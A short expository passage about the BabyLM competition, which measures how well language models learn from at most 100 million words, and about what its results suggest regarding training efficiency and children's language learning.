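The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from at most 100 million words. In its first year, the best entries did better on tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. People designed these entries, which shows that much of the waste in ordinary training can be removed without evolutionary search. However, the tests did not cover most of what a large language model can do. It is also unclear how much of a child's advantage over language models comes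 from inherited structure and how much from sight, touch and conversation.
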